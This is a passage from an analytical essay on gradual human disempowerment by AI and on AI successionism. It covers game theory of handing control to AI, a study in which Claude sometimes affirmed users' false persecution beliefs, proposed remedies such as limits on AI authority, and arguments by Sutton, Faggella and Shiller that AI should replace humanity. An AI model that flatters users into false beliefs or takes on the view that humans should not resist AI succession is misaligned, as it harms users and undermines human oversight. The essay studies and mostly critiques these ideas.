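|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A hands over control** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by handing over control, and the same is true for B. If the countries choose only once and cannot bind each other, a perfectly loyal adviser to each would recommend handing over control. Each country would then score 2, although both could have scored 3 by keeping control.

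Davidson expects leaders to face such choices repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Each country could keep people in charge for as long as the other did, and hand over control permanently if the other cheated. A country that cheated would gain one point at once, then lose one point in every later round. If $\delta$ is how much a leader values the next round compared with the present one, keeping the agreement pays when

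$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \geq 1, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \geq \frac{1}{2}$$

A loyal AI would help here by reminding its user that cheating now could bring retaliation later. But that threat works only if the other country can still retaliate, and it might not be able to if a short head start in AI gave the cheating country a permanent lead.

The other country also has to find out that someone has cheated. Davidson explains why this could be hard in his best case against his own view. One country's AI cannot verify another's without inspecting its code and training data. The second country refuses the inspection because the first country's AI is also unverified and might pass on what it learns.

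One of Kulveit's co-authors adds that rulers might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power, after which their AI acts without constraint. Leaders who refused could lose out to those who accepted. Even people who want to cooperate may disagree about how to divide the gains. If safe AI were much slower or more expensive, competition could push people to use unsafe AI even if they knew how to build safe AI. Davidson would count this last case as misalignment, and he has a point, but better alignment research would not prevent it unless it also made safe AI faster or cheaper.

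A loyal AI would remove some causes of disempowerment, such as ignorance, poor negotiating and AI systems that work against their own users, but it would not give people anything to bargain with. A citizen with a brilliant AI lawyer would still have little to offer a government that doesn't need her work, taxes or obedience. Davidson's argument is much stronger for presidents and company heads, who start with power and need to reach agreement with fewer people.

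### Whether people would choose AI that tells them the truth

Loyal AI can warn people only if they use it. In the same argument against his own view, Davidson imagines that companies sell AI that flatters customers and plays down long-term dangers, because customers like that. Governments prefer AI that justifies their policies. A minority uses honest AI, but everyone else treats its warnings as political attacks. The minority can keep its share of the world's wealth by investing, but that share might be less than 1%.

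Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though he still thinks it unlikely. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and he thinks this truthfulness might carry over to subjects where they can't. Another participant asks why political leaders so often listen to bad advisers today, when better ones are presumably available.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about what users like. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote it, and their two co-authors had also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. For example, a woman who wants to save a forest might ask an AI to write her comment on a plan to clear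 it. If the comment doesn't express her view, her action conflicts with her values.

The team used AI models to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the ratings mostly measure the potential for disempowerment rather than actual disempowerment. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In some of these, Claude agreed that strangers or government agencies were persecuting the user. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer.

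Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). The team also found signs that some users had adopted false beliefs (0.048% of conversations) or acted against their values (0.018%). Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. These percentages are small, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations.

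Sharma and colleagues studied users' opinions in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Users were less approving than average when they showed signs of having acted against their values, but more approving when they had come to believe something false. That fits Davidson's worry, since people can't object to a false belief they haven't noticed. But users rated whole conversations and never saw what a more candid AI would have written, so the ratings don't show that they would have rejected a more candid answer.

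The potential for disempowerment also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause might be changes in Claude, in what people were willing to tell it, or in who left ratings.

These figures are not evidence that humanity is permanently losing influence. The team looked at each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether a user later changed her mind. Their definition also measures something different from power. By that definition, a billionaire who believes a conspiracy theory is situationally disempowered, but a well-informed prisoner who acts on her values is not. Sharma and colleagues describe the loss in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent and structural than the kind they measured.

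### When lost skills would matter

People who rely on AI may also lose skills, a worry that CBS News reported in October 2026. Sharma and colleagues do not count every such loss as disempowering. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go using satellite navigation.

The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in 2006 and resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. The academy could resume because it still had books, instruments and people who remembered how to use them. A society that wanted to take its railways or hospitals back from AI would likewise need people who could run them, or enough time to train some.

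Lost skills therefore slow recovery, but they prevent it only if nobody can relearn them before the service that depends on them collapses. A loyal AI could teach them, perhaps better than any human teacher, but an AI that people were trying to replace might not.

### Whether people would resist

Davidson thinks that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because a slow process gives people time to understand and respond to it. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, also expects a response. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticizes Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has developed an "accumulative" account of existential risk from AI, for leaving this response out of their gradual scenarios.

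Kasirzadeh describes a "perfect storm" of many smaller harms that build on each other: manipulation, attacks on digital and biological security, surveillance, falling trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Together they weaken society until some further event causes an irreversible collapse. Kulveit and colleagues most fear a different result, a machine-run society that might work smoothly while people had no say in it.

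Both accounts explain how people would be harmed, but Jedlička's "mechanism-based" criticism is that they leave out how those people would respond. They might protest, strike, vote for new laws or fight. In his view, both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that slows or reverses the decline. In the earlier example, people lost 10 points of economic influence. If they won back half a point for every point still missing, the loss would settle at about 6.7 points instead of growing.

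Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks that highly skilled workers who lose their jobs to AI may be better at organising than earlier workers.

People might respond to extremely advanced AI before it arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of such AI changes society enough to redirect AI's development. In that case, a widely believed warning about disempowerment might help prevent it.

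Past resistance to mechanisation had mixed results. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and mechanisation continued. The courts had some of the Swing rioters hanged and sent hundreds to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the threshing machines the rioters had attacked did not return on the old scale.

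Jedlička is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, and that automated police could prevent a revolt. The gap in their argument is timing, because people have to lose the power to resist before they want to use it badly enough. That could happen if wages rose for years and then collapsed, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations, and the police were automated in the meantime. If mass unemployment came before automated police, the state would still need human officers to control millions of angry people.

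Kasirzadeh's argument leaves out repair. Banks improve their security after a theft, and governments change the law after a scandal, so she has to explain why damage would build up faster than people could fix it. Adding conflict to her account might not make it less alarming, though, because riots and repression could weaken the same institutions further.

Jedlička does not claim that resistance would succeed. He accepts that a failed uprising might strengthen those in power for decades, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. His criticism is a reason to think that a smooth and universal decline is less likely.

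He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. If people kept control in even one large region, the loss would not be universal, and other regions might learn from its example. But that region would have to survive competition from the rest.

### How the proposed remedies would work

Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they suggest several kinds of partial remedy.

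**Measures of influence** would help people notice they were losing it while they could still act. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. They would also track how much popular content people create and how complicated laws have become. Such figures can mislead, because if a manager approves 400 AI recommendations a day without reading them, a survey might record 400 human decisions. Counting how often people overrule the AI, and how often those decisions take effect, would be more informative, as would testing whether a hospital can operate for a day without AI.

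**Limits on AI authority** would preserve people's power directly. The law could require human approval for important decisions, stop AI systems from owning property, or tax AI to subsidise human work. A law that binds every company in a country removes the fear of losing business to a less careful domestic rival. But if an AI could approve loans for a tenth of what human staff cost, banks would have a strong reason to keep just one employee to sign whatever it recommends. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to try harder to evade limits that cost more, and they regard most limits as stopgaps. Limits that cost little compared with what they protect, such as a ban on letting AI command armed forces without human consent, would probably work best.

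**AI delegates** would represent people in negotiations that are too fast or complicated for them to follow. A tenants' group could send one to bargain with a landlord's AI, or a town could use one to examine a 10,000-page planning law. Delegates are a practical form of the loyal-AI proposal and have the same limits. The tenants might also do worse than they realised if the landlord's company built their delegate, or could afford a far more capable one for itself. Public funding and independent testing could reduce that danger, but only while the public still had enough influence to demand them.

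**International agreement** addresses the competition that the other remedies leave in place. Without it, countries that limit AI may fall behind, and the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least say. Davidson is fairly hopeful, because only a few states lead in AI and their own AI systems could help them negotiate. An agreement would still have to settle who gives up what, and inspectors would need a way to detect cheating. Large data centres are hard to hide, but it is difficult to tell from outside what their computers are doing. Governments would also have to agree before any of them gained a lead so large that it no longer needed the others' consent.

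## What a post-human civilization is, and whether replacing humanity would be a loss

Limits on AI and international agreements are worth the trouble only if people ought to stay in charge. Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that they should, and a few would accept human extinction if the successors were good enough. Their view is easy to confuse with two milder ones: that people may use technology to change themselves, and that greatly changed beings could live beside people who stay as they are. Acting on any of the three could produce a post-human civilization, but the end of humanity is acceptable only under the first.

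### Changing, coexisting and replacing

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one capacity far beyond any present human's. He discusses three such capacities: staying healthy and active, thinking, and feeling and responding well to life.

By this definition, a woman who took a drug that kept her healthy for 500 years would be posthuman, even if she were otherwise ordinary, but a man who reached 110 with good medical care would not. The definition has no species requirement, so it also covers a mind running on a computer and an AI that was never human. People who want longer lives and people who want machines to succeed humanity can therefore both say they favour a posthuman future.

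Bostrom argued that some ways of being posthuman would be very good, and that people could have reason to want to become posthuman themselves. Wanting to become posthuman, for example by living for 500 years, does not imply wanting anyone else to die.

Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes two views about what should happen, the coexistence view and the replacement view. Supporters of both want people to create or become a posthuman species, but only supporters of the replacement view want that species to then replace humanity.

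Supporters of either view may also disagree about where the posthumans should come from. In an earlier essay, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Torres distinguishes people who hope to upload their minds to computers from people who would build entirely separate AIs. The investor Peter Thiel wants neither. When an interviewer asked him whether the human race should survive, he hesitated at length before saying yes. He then said he wanted people to transform their minds and whole bodies, but he would rather keep his body than become a program that simulates him.

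Uploading may not preserve the person who tries it. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci calls it an expensive form of suicide. Torres agrees, because two copies of the same mind could run at once, one in France and one in China, and a single person cannot be in both places. This argument shows that two copies cannot both be the original person, but it leaves open whether a single copy could be. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec imagined a robot surgeon replacing a conscious patient's brain with a simulation layer by layer, so that the patient never noticed a break. If Pigliucci is right even about such cases and everyone uploaded, the whole population would die by mistake, and the digital minds left behind would believe they had survived.

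### What Moravec, Sutton and Faggella have said

Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Moravec as writing that human genes had "finally outsmarted themselves". He expected machines to replace people, but he thought of the machines as "the children of our minds" and welcomed their success.

Richard Sutton is a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by reward. He has said plainly that he could accept a future without people, though he has not called on anyone to kill them. He calls succession to AI inevitable, says that the machines might "displace us from existence", and adds that "we should not resist". In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer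 then asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". *Can Humanity Survive AI* reports that he told another interviewer that human understanding and consciousness could continue "without meat humans".

The market researcher Daniel Faggella organises symposia on what he calls a "Worthy Successor", an AI so good that people would want it to take their place. Sigal Samuel attended one in New York in September 2025 and described it in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026). Faggella told the audience that consciousness might be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, a flame whose current torch is humanity. If AI could carry the flame further, he asked, shouldn't people let it? He would approve only if the AI were conscious, because an AI that killed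 everyone and had no experiences would not be carrying the flame.

These three therefore differ from Bostrom, whose argument about posthumans concerns what people might want to become.

### Weaker statements from Altman, Musk and others

Critics often attribute Sutton's view to people who have said something weaker. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* discusses a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that humanity could either start digital intelligence off and then "fade into an evolutionary tree branch" or find a way to merge with the machines. He argued for merging to avoid the first outcome. He was not asking for extinction, though someone may reasonably find a merger appalling.

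In October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a "great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many people read the post as saying that AI should replace humanity. The comparison suggests that humanity's main purpose is to start something else. But Musk did not say what should happen to people afterwards, and in 2015 he argued with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who thought that people should let digital minds take over.

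Other people in the industry are resigned to losing control without welcoming it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule over everyone. He said this was not his preferred outcome, but it was better than everyone dying.

### AI successionism

Samuel calls people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir "AI successionists." They believe AIs could become morally better than people, so they think it is wrong to restrain AIs or even to align them with human values. They would hand the world over to AI even if humanity then died out.

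Some guests at the New York symposium were transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve human beings, while others hoped for descendants that would leave humanity behind. A biologist wanted AI to work out how best to merge with people, and expected only a select group to survive. A researcher from a large AI company would not mind if nobody survived. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on in AIs because companies had trained them on human writing.

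Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and Samuel concludes that the view is becoming highly influential. There is less evidence for that than for the claim that some people hold the view. People can attend a symposium without agreeing with its organiser. Having "e/acc" in a social media profile is also weak evidence of holding the view. It stands for effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. The movement's founder, Guillaume Verdon, wrote that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", but many people use the label simply to show that they like fast technological progress. The virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier says he meets many AI workers who think it would be good to wipe people out, but he doesn't name them, so nobody can check how many there are or how serious they were.

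*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests why successionism appeals to people who build AI. Someone who thinks their work may endanger humanity, but wants to be a good person, can ease that conflict by telling themselves that the danger is small or that better people should build AI first. Or they can decide that humanity is deeply flawed and that replacing it would be no tragedy. This may explain why some people adopt successionism, but a comforting idea can also be true, so the argument for it still needs an answer.

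The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström also wrote about AI successionism on Substack in 2026. Torres complains that Häggström's article and Samuel's concentrate on people who would build separate AI successors, and so may leave readers thinking that nobody else in Silicon Valley favours a future that would end the human species. According to Torres, many people there reject AI successionism only because they want to become the posthumans themselves.

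### Torres's argument that coexistence would not last

Torres does not believe that people who want posthumans and unchanged humans to live side by side could get what they want. Their argument has five steps:

1. Posthumans would run the economy, science and politics.
2. Unchanged humans would then contribute nothing that posthumans needed.
3. They would still use land, energy and other finite resources, which posthumans could put to purposes they thought better.
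4. Posthumans would have no reason to keep beings who were useless and in the way.
5. Humanity would therefore die out soon after posthumans took charge, whatever the supporters of coexistence intended.

Torres adds that some people might see an ethical reason to let humanity end. According to Torres, Yudkowsky once wondered whether people were "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around, and compared still creating biological humans in a posthuman world to choosing to have a disabled child. The comparison is offensive, but it is about who should be born and does not imply that anyone already alive should die.

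The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. A very rich civilization could keep everyone alive at little cost, so being useless would doom people only if posthumans hardly cared about them.

How much posthumans cared about humans might depend on whether they had once been human themselves. People who had uploaded themselves or lengthened their lives would remember being ordinary humans, and would have parents, friends and perhaps children who had not done the same. Some would still be cruel or indifferent, as some people are now, but they would have more reason to care than an AI that had never had a human relative. Torres's argument is therefore weakest against people who want to become posthuman, the audience Torres most wants to reach.

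In 2002, the bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi warned that posthumans might see ordinary people as inferior and enslave or slaughter them, or that ordinary people might strike first. Bostrom replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that societies already contain people of very different abilities who live under the same laws. He also thought that two sharply separate groups were unlikely to form, and that there would more probably be a continuum, with some people slightly enhanced, others greatly enhanced and many in between.

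This reply is convincing for a society in which the most capable person is perhaps three times as capable as the average, but less so for one whose leading members think a million times faster than everyone else. The law protects weaker people today partly because the strong need others to enforce it and can't be sure of winning without them.

Time also favours Torres. Suppose that in any given year there is a 0.1% chance that posthumans stop tolerating humans. The chance that humans last a thousand years is then

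$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

and the chance that they last ten thousand years is less than one in 20,000. Coexistence can last only if the danger keeps falling. If the yearly risk halved every century, the total risk over all future time would be only about 18%. Laws and customs that grew stronger with age could have that effect, but unchanged humans would have little power to make sure they did. Torres therefore has a much better case that coexistence would be precarious than that it would end within "a brief moment", as they put it.

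Unchanged humans could also disappear without anyone forcing them out, if fewer people in each generation wanted to remain unchanged. People could regret that outcome, but it would not show that posthumans had found humans useless.

Even if Torres is right about all five steps, supporters of coexistence would be mistaken about what is possible, but this would not mean they secretly favour extinction. Torres counts Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among the "pro-extinctionists". Amodei has written that AI might let people increase their intelligence and one day run human minds as software, and that this carries risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that the species should die out, so the label rests on what Torres expects to follow from Amodei's hopes.

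### How some of the people Torres criticises reply

Torres has a stronger complaint about the word "humanity". Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that "humanity should not go extinct and be replaced by something bleak". Torres's Truthdig essay *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* points out that the two writers count posthuman descendants as part of humanity. *Homo sapiens* could therefore die out without "human extinction" in their sense, which most readers would not guess.

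Soares does not insist on a future run by biological humans. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he says he would count it as a win if strange artificial minds filled the future and enjoyed themselves in ways he could barely understand. He objects to the AIs he thinks companies are about to build because he expects those AIs to leave the universe without joy or wonder. But someone can value their descendants without wanting to make way for them, just as a grandmother who thinks of her grandchildren as the family's future may still want to live.

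The writer Scott Alexander defends building superintelligence once scientists have had the time and resources to align it. He argues that banning it forever would condemn people to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres replies that Alexander's favoured scenario, "Plan A", ends with people handing all power to virtuous AIs, and that its supporters have not thought through how nearly everyone else would react. Torres claims that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose such a handover, but cites no survey. Supporters of a handover would still have to explain what would happen to those who refused.

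### What the TESCREAL label covers

Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined "TESCREAL" as a name for seven related movements:

- **Transhumanism** aims to enhance human beings with technology.
- **Extropianism** and **cosmism** look forward to new kinds of mind spreading through space.
- **Singularitarianism** is the belief that superhuman intelligence will arrive fairly soon.
- **Rationalism** is a community, which Yudkowsky founded, that tries to reason better.
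- **Effective altruism** seeks the ways of doing the most good.
- **Longtermism** gives great moral weight to the distant future.

Torres was part of this community from 2009 to 2019. In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), they call TESCREAL Silicon Valley's orthodox worldview and say it aims for a "cosmic posthuman utopia", in which trillions of digital people live in computer simulations across many galaxies. Torres says every major company racing to build superintelligence emerged from these movements, and that the founders wanted this utopia before they wanted profits.

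Some of the connections implied by the label are real. Bostrom helped found an international transhumanist association, wrote the usual definition of existential risk and influenced longtermism. Yudkowsky worked on superintelligence before he founded Rationalism. Someone who wants to know why AI companies talk about uploading minds will learn more from this history than from the companies' accounts.

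However, Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* calls the beliefs loosely connected and questions whether the label is informative. It reveals little about a particular person's views. An effective altruist who gives 10% of her salary to buy malaria nets may never have thought about colonising space. The label also groups people who disagree about whether to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky wants to stop its development because he thinks it will kill everyone, while e/acc supporters, whose movement also draws on these ideas, want it as soon as possible. In Mindplex, R.U. Sirius, a former editor of the transhumanist magazine *h+*, also questions Torres's account of the early movement.

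The term TESCREAL is also used loosely. In *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, Wallens (2026) uses it to explain why AI company employees warn of extinction, and says that Extropians consider cloning the best way to improve humanity. Asterisk's description of the Extropians instead mentions space settlement and new kinds of mind. An employee's warning could be right whatever movement they belonged to.

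### The case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller makes the most direct argument for replacing humanity in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if they can do so with fairly little sacrifice. People may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and psychological traits they choose, and these beings could have much better lives than humans do. Shiller concludes that humanity should engineer its own extinction so that such beings can have the planet's resources.

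The argument for replacing humanity rests on premises less outlandish than its conclusion. Parents already make sacrifices so that their children will live better than they did, and few people think that a being's happiness counts for less because of what it is made of. No one would have to die early, because people could stop having children and live out their own lives while the new beings took over.

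But a better use of most of the Earth's resources does not require extinction. Suppose the world has 100 units of resources. Each unit does one unit of good when humans use it and ten when artificial beings do. In a world of humans alone, the total is 100. If humans kept one unit and gave the successors 99, it would be

$$1 + 99 \times 10 = 991$$

Complete replacement would bring the total to 1,000. On these invented numbers, nearly all of the benefit comes from creating the new beings, and removing the last humans adds less than 1%. Shiller could answer that the extra nine units are still worth having. But his first premise requires the sacrifice to be small, and for many people, giving up children and the continuation of everything they belong to would be an enormous sacrifice.

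Sutton's comparison with children adds another reason, because people usually hope their successors will do well without trying to control them. But parents don't normally have to disappear for their children to thrive, and a child who murdered the family would not deserve the inheritance. The claim that succession is inevitable doesn't support Sutton's advice either, because death is also inevitable and doctors are still right to resist it.

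A comment on the LessWrong post *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* defends a more moderate position. The commenter imagines a forest much better than any on Earth. They would be glad to see it replace many poorer forests, but not all of them, because variety has value too. Applied to people, this reasoning supports creating some artificial minds with excellent lives while keeping humanity in existence.

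In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), David Shapiro, who writes about AI and once believed in replacing humanity himself, considers the argument that AI should succeed humans because it will be more capable. No law of nature requires humans to remain superior to machines, which could in principle redesign both their software and their bodies. This is a good reason to expect AI to surpass people, but being surpassed, as people already are at chess, doesn't oblige them to give up what they have.

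### Consent, and what existing people would lose

Replacing humanity by force would destroy the plans, families and home that people alive now want to keep. Voluntary replacement would need everyone's agreement, because each adult can decide whether to upload or have children, but only for themselves. If just 1% of 8 billion people refused to let humanity end, supporters of complete replacement would have to settle for coexistence or override 80 million people.

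In interviews, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio has accused Page and Sutton of playing dice with humanity's future. The complaint applies even if the successor someone hopes for would be wonderful, because nobody has yet shown that we would get that successor.

Samuel objects to the idea that a more valuable species should replace humanity. She argues that value is always value to someone, and that people are valuable to themselves. Someone like Shiller could accept this and reply that the successors' lives would be valuable to the successors themselves. Samuel's argument does not show that those lives would count for less, but it does undermine the idea that a cosmic judge could rule that humans had no claim to continue.

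She does not want to stop humanity from changing, since diet and technology have been changing people for thousands of years. She thinks humanism has neglected the question of which changes people should want.

### If nobody is there to enjoy it

A successor could be highly intelligent without having any experiences. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a society of great economic and technological achievement that contains nobody whose welfare matters. He compares it to a Disneyland without children. Shiller's argument would fail in such a case, because nobody would have the better lives that were supposed to justify replacing humanity.

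Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in AI. A system that learned from human writing can describe joy in convincing detail whether or not it feels any, so its reports of feelings are weak evidence that it has them.

Someone who simply multiplies probabilities by values might still be willing to gamble. If there were a 10% chance that the successors would be conscious, and a world of them would then be 20 times as good as a human one, the expected value would be

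$$0.1 \times 20 = 2$$

or twice that of the human world. But the gamble carries a 90% chance of an empty world with no way back, and waiting would cost very little by comparison. If the successors' civilization could last a million years, a century's delay to study consciousness would use up 0.01% of that time. The LessWrong essay *Unpicking Extinction* makes the general point that people should by default delay extinction, because it is irreversible and delay keeps their options open. Even a committed supporter of replacement has reason to accept this, at least until somebody finds out what AIs experience.

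### Dean Ball's defence of human primacy

Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI but speaks here for himself, argues that humans should remain the world's leading actors even if machines become wiser. He made the case in a Harvard lecture in October 2026 and published it the next month as *The Silent Consensus* on OpenAI's site and in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

The "silent consensus", which Ball finds common among people who work on AI, is the belief that humans will inevitably give up their primacy, or at least that it is hard to imagine how they could keep it. Competition would bring about gradual disempowerment, and people would become passengers in a very comfortable car. Ball says that this is not a secret plan and that many who expect this outcome do not want it. Because the belief is about losing influence rather than dying out, someone could accept it and still reject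 successionism.

Ball bases his defence on humanity's past rather than its intelligence, which he expects machines to exceed. Humans came "up out of the mud", built societies, discovered morality and law, made music and wrote their own history. He describes civilization as a flame that people have tended and that belongs to them, whereas Faggella describes a flame that may need a better carrier. Ball adds that a citizen keeps her standing even if her neighbour has better judgment, and he sees no reason why a cleverer machine should change that.

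The comparison with a citizen is his best point, because it explains why being less intelligent would not justify taking away people's right to run their own lives. But it supports equal standing better than it supports primacy. A citizen has a vote whether or not she is cleverer than her neighbour, but that vote does not entitle her to rule him. If AIs turned out to be conscious and have interests of their own, the same principle might give them some standing too.

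The appeal to history has a similar limit. Ball accepts that machines trained on the human record are in some sense heirs to it, though he thinks humans have a claim to it that the machines lack. That is plausible for an AI that only read about the past, but it is harder to deny the human claim to a historian born in Leeds in 1990 who uploads her mind at 70 and still remembers her childhood. Ball's argument is therefore stronger against separate AI successors than against changed humans.

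The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* objects that Ball never explains what makes human life valuable, and so has no convincing answer to anyone who thinks something else would be better. The criticism is partly fair, because Ball openly calls himself a human chauvinist, which states an allegiance more than it defends one. But people do not usually need a theory of value to be entitled to keep what is theirs, so Ball's case can stand as a claim about who has the right to decide.

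The Salient also objects to Ball's remedies. It reports that he suggested limiting access to dangerous AI knowledge and perhaps nationalising the industry, which could leave a few people in charge of it. Others who share Ball's aim have not found an easy way to achieve it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, notes that the alignment researcher Jan Leike has disavowed the consensus and that another researcher, Boaz Barak, wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI. Mowshowitz thinks every plan he has seen for keeping control of superintelligence is either unstable or worse than a handover, and that the only better course is not to build it.

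### Four cases

Four imaginary futures show where these views differ. In the first, a billion people upload their minds by choice, while the rest stay human and continue to run their own societies. In the second, everyone freely decides not to have children, the last humans die in comfort, and conscious, happy AIs carry on. The third is the same except that the AIs have no experiences. In the fourth, conscious, happy AIs replace humanity by massacring it.

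The table also uses what Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls an equivalence view. On this view, extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad, and the absence of humans afterwards is not a further loss. Supporters of "further-loss" views think that this absence can itself be a great loss. The table's verdicts apply each view's principles to cases that its supporters did not discuss in exactly this form.

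| Case | Existential catastrophe, as Bostrom defines it? | Equivalence view | Shiller's argument | Ball's human primacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some upload, others stay human | No | Fine, unless uploading kills people | An improvement if the uploads live better | Acceptable if humans still lead |
| Humans stop having children; happy conscious AIs follow | Not if the AIs make good use of the future | Little or nothing wrong | What he recommends | A loss |
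| Humans stop having children; unconscious AIs follow | Yes, if value requires experience | The same as with conscious AIs | A loss | A loss |
| Massacre; happy conscious AIs follow | Not necessarily | Terrible | The cost to humans is far too high | Terrible |

The first column follows from Bostrom's concern with the potential of intelligent life that originated on Earth, which AIs could carry on. Under his definition, a massacre of 8 billion people might therefore not count as an existential catastrophe if the killers went on to build a splendid civilization. This is consistent with the massacre being the worst crime in history, which it would be.

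Torres's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, published in Truthdig, distinguishes "terminal" extinction, in which the human species disappears forever, from "final" extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. The last three cases are all terminal extinctions, but none is final if unconscious machines can count as successors. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose members want people to stop having children for the sake of the environment, would welcome final extinction, while AI successionists would regard it as a disaster.

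Torres describes existential risk as anything that would prevent a cosmic posthuman utopia. This definition is too narrow, since Bostrom's wording would also cover an asteroid that destroyed a humanity with no interest in space. But it has some basis in Bostrom's 2002 paper, which includes a category called "crunches", in which human life continues but people permanently lose the chance to develop into posthumans. Under that category, a world of healthy, free and contented humans who could never become posthuman would count as an existential catastrophe, while the peaceful end of the species in the second case might not.

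Equivalence views also have an odd result, because they treat the second and third cases alike. Nobody suffers more in the third case, but the second leads to a world full of happy lives and the third to an empty one. Someone who thinks the third is worse must believe that good lives in the future matter even if nobody now alive would miss them. Shiller's argument starts from that belief. People can share it and still reject his conclusion, because humans could be among those who live the good lives.
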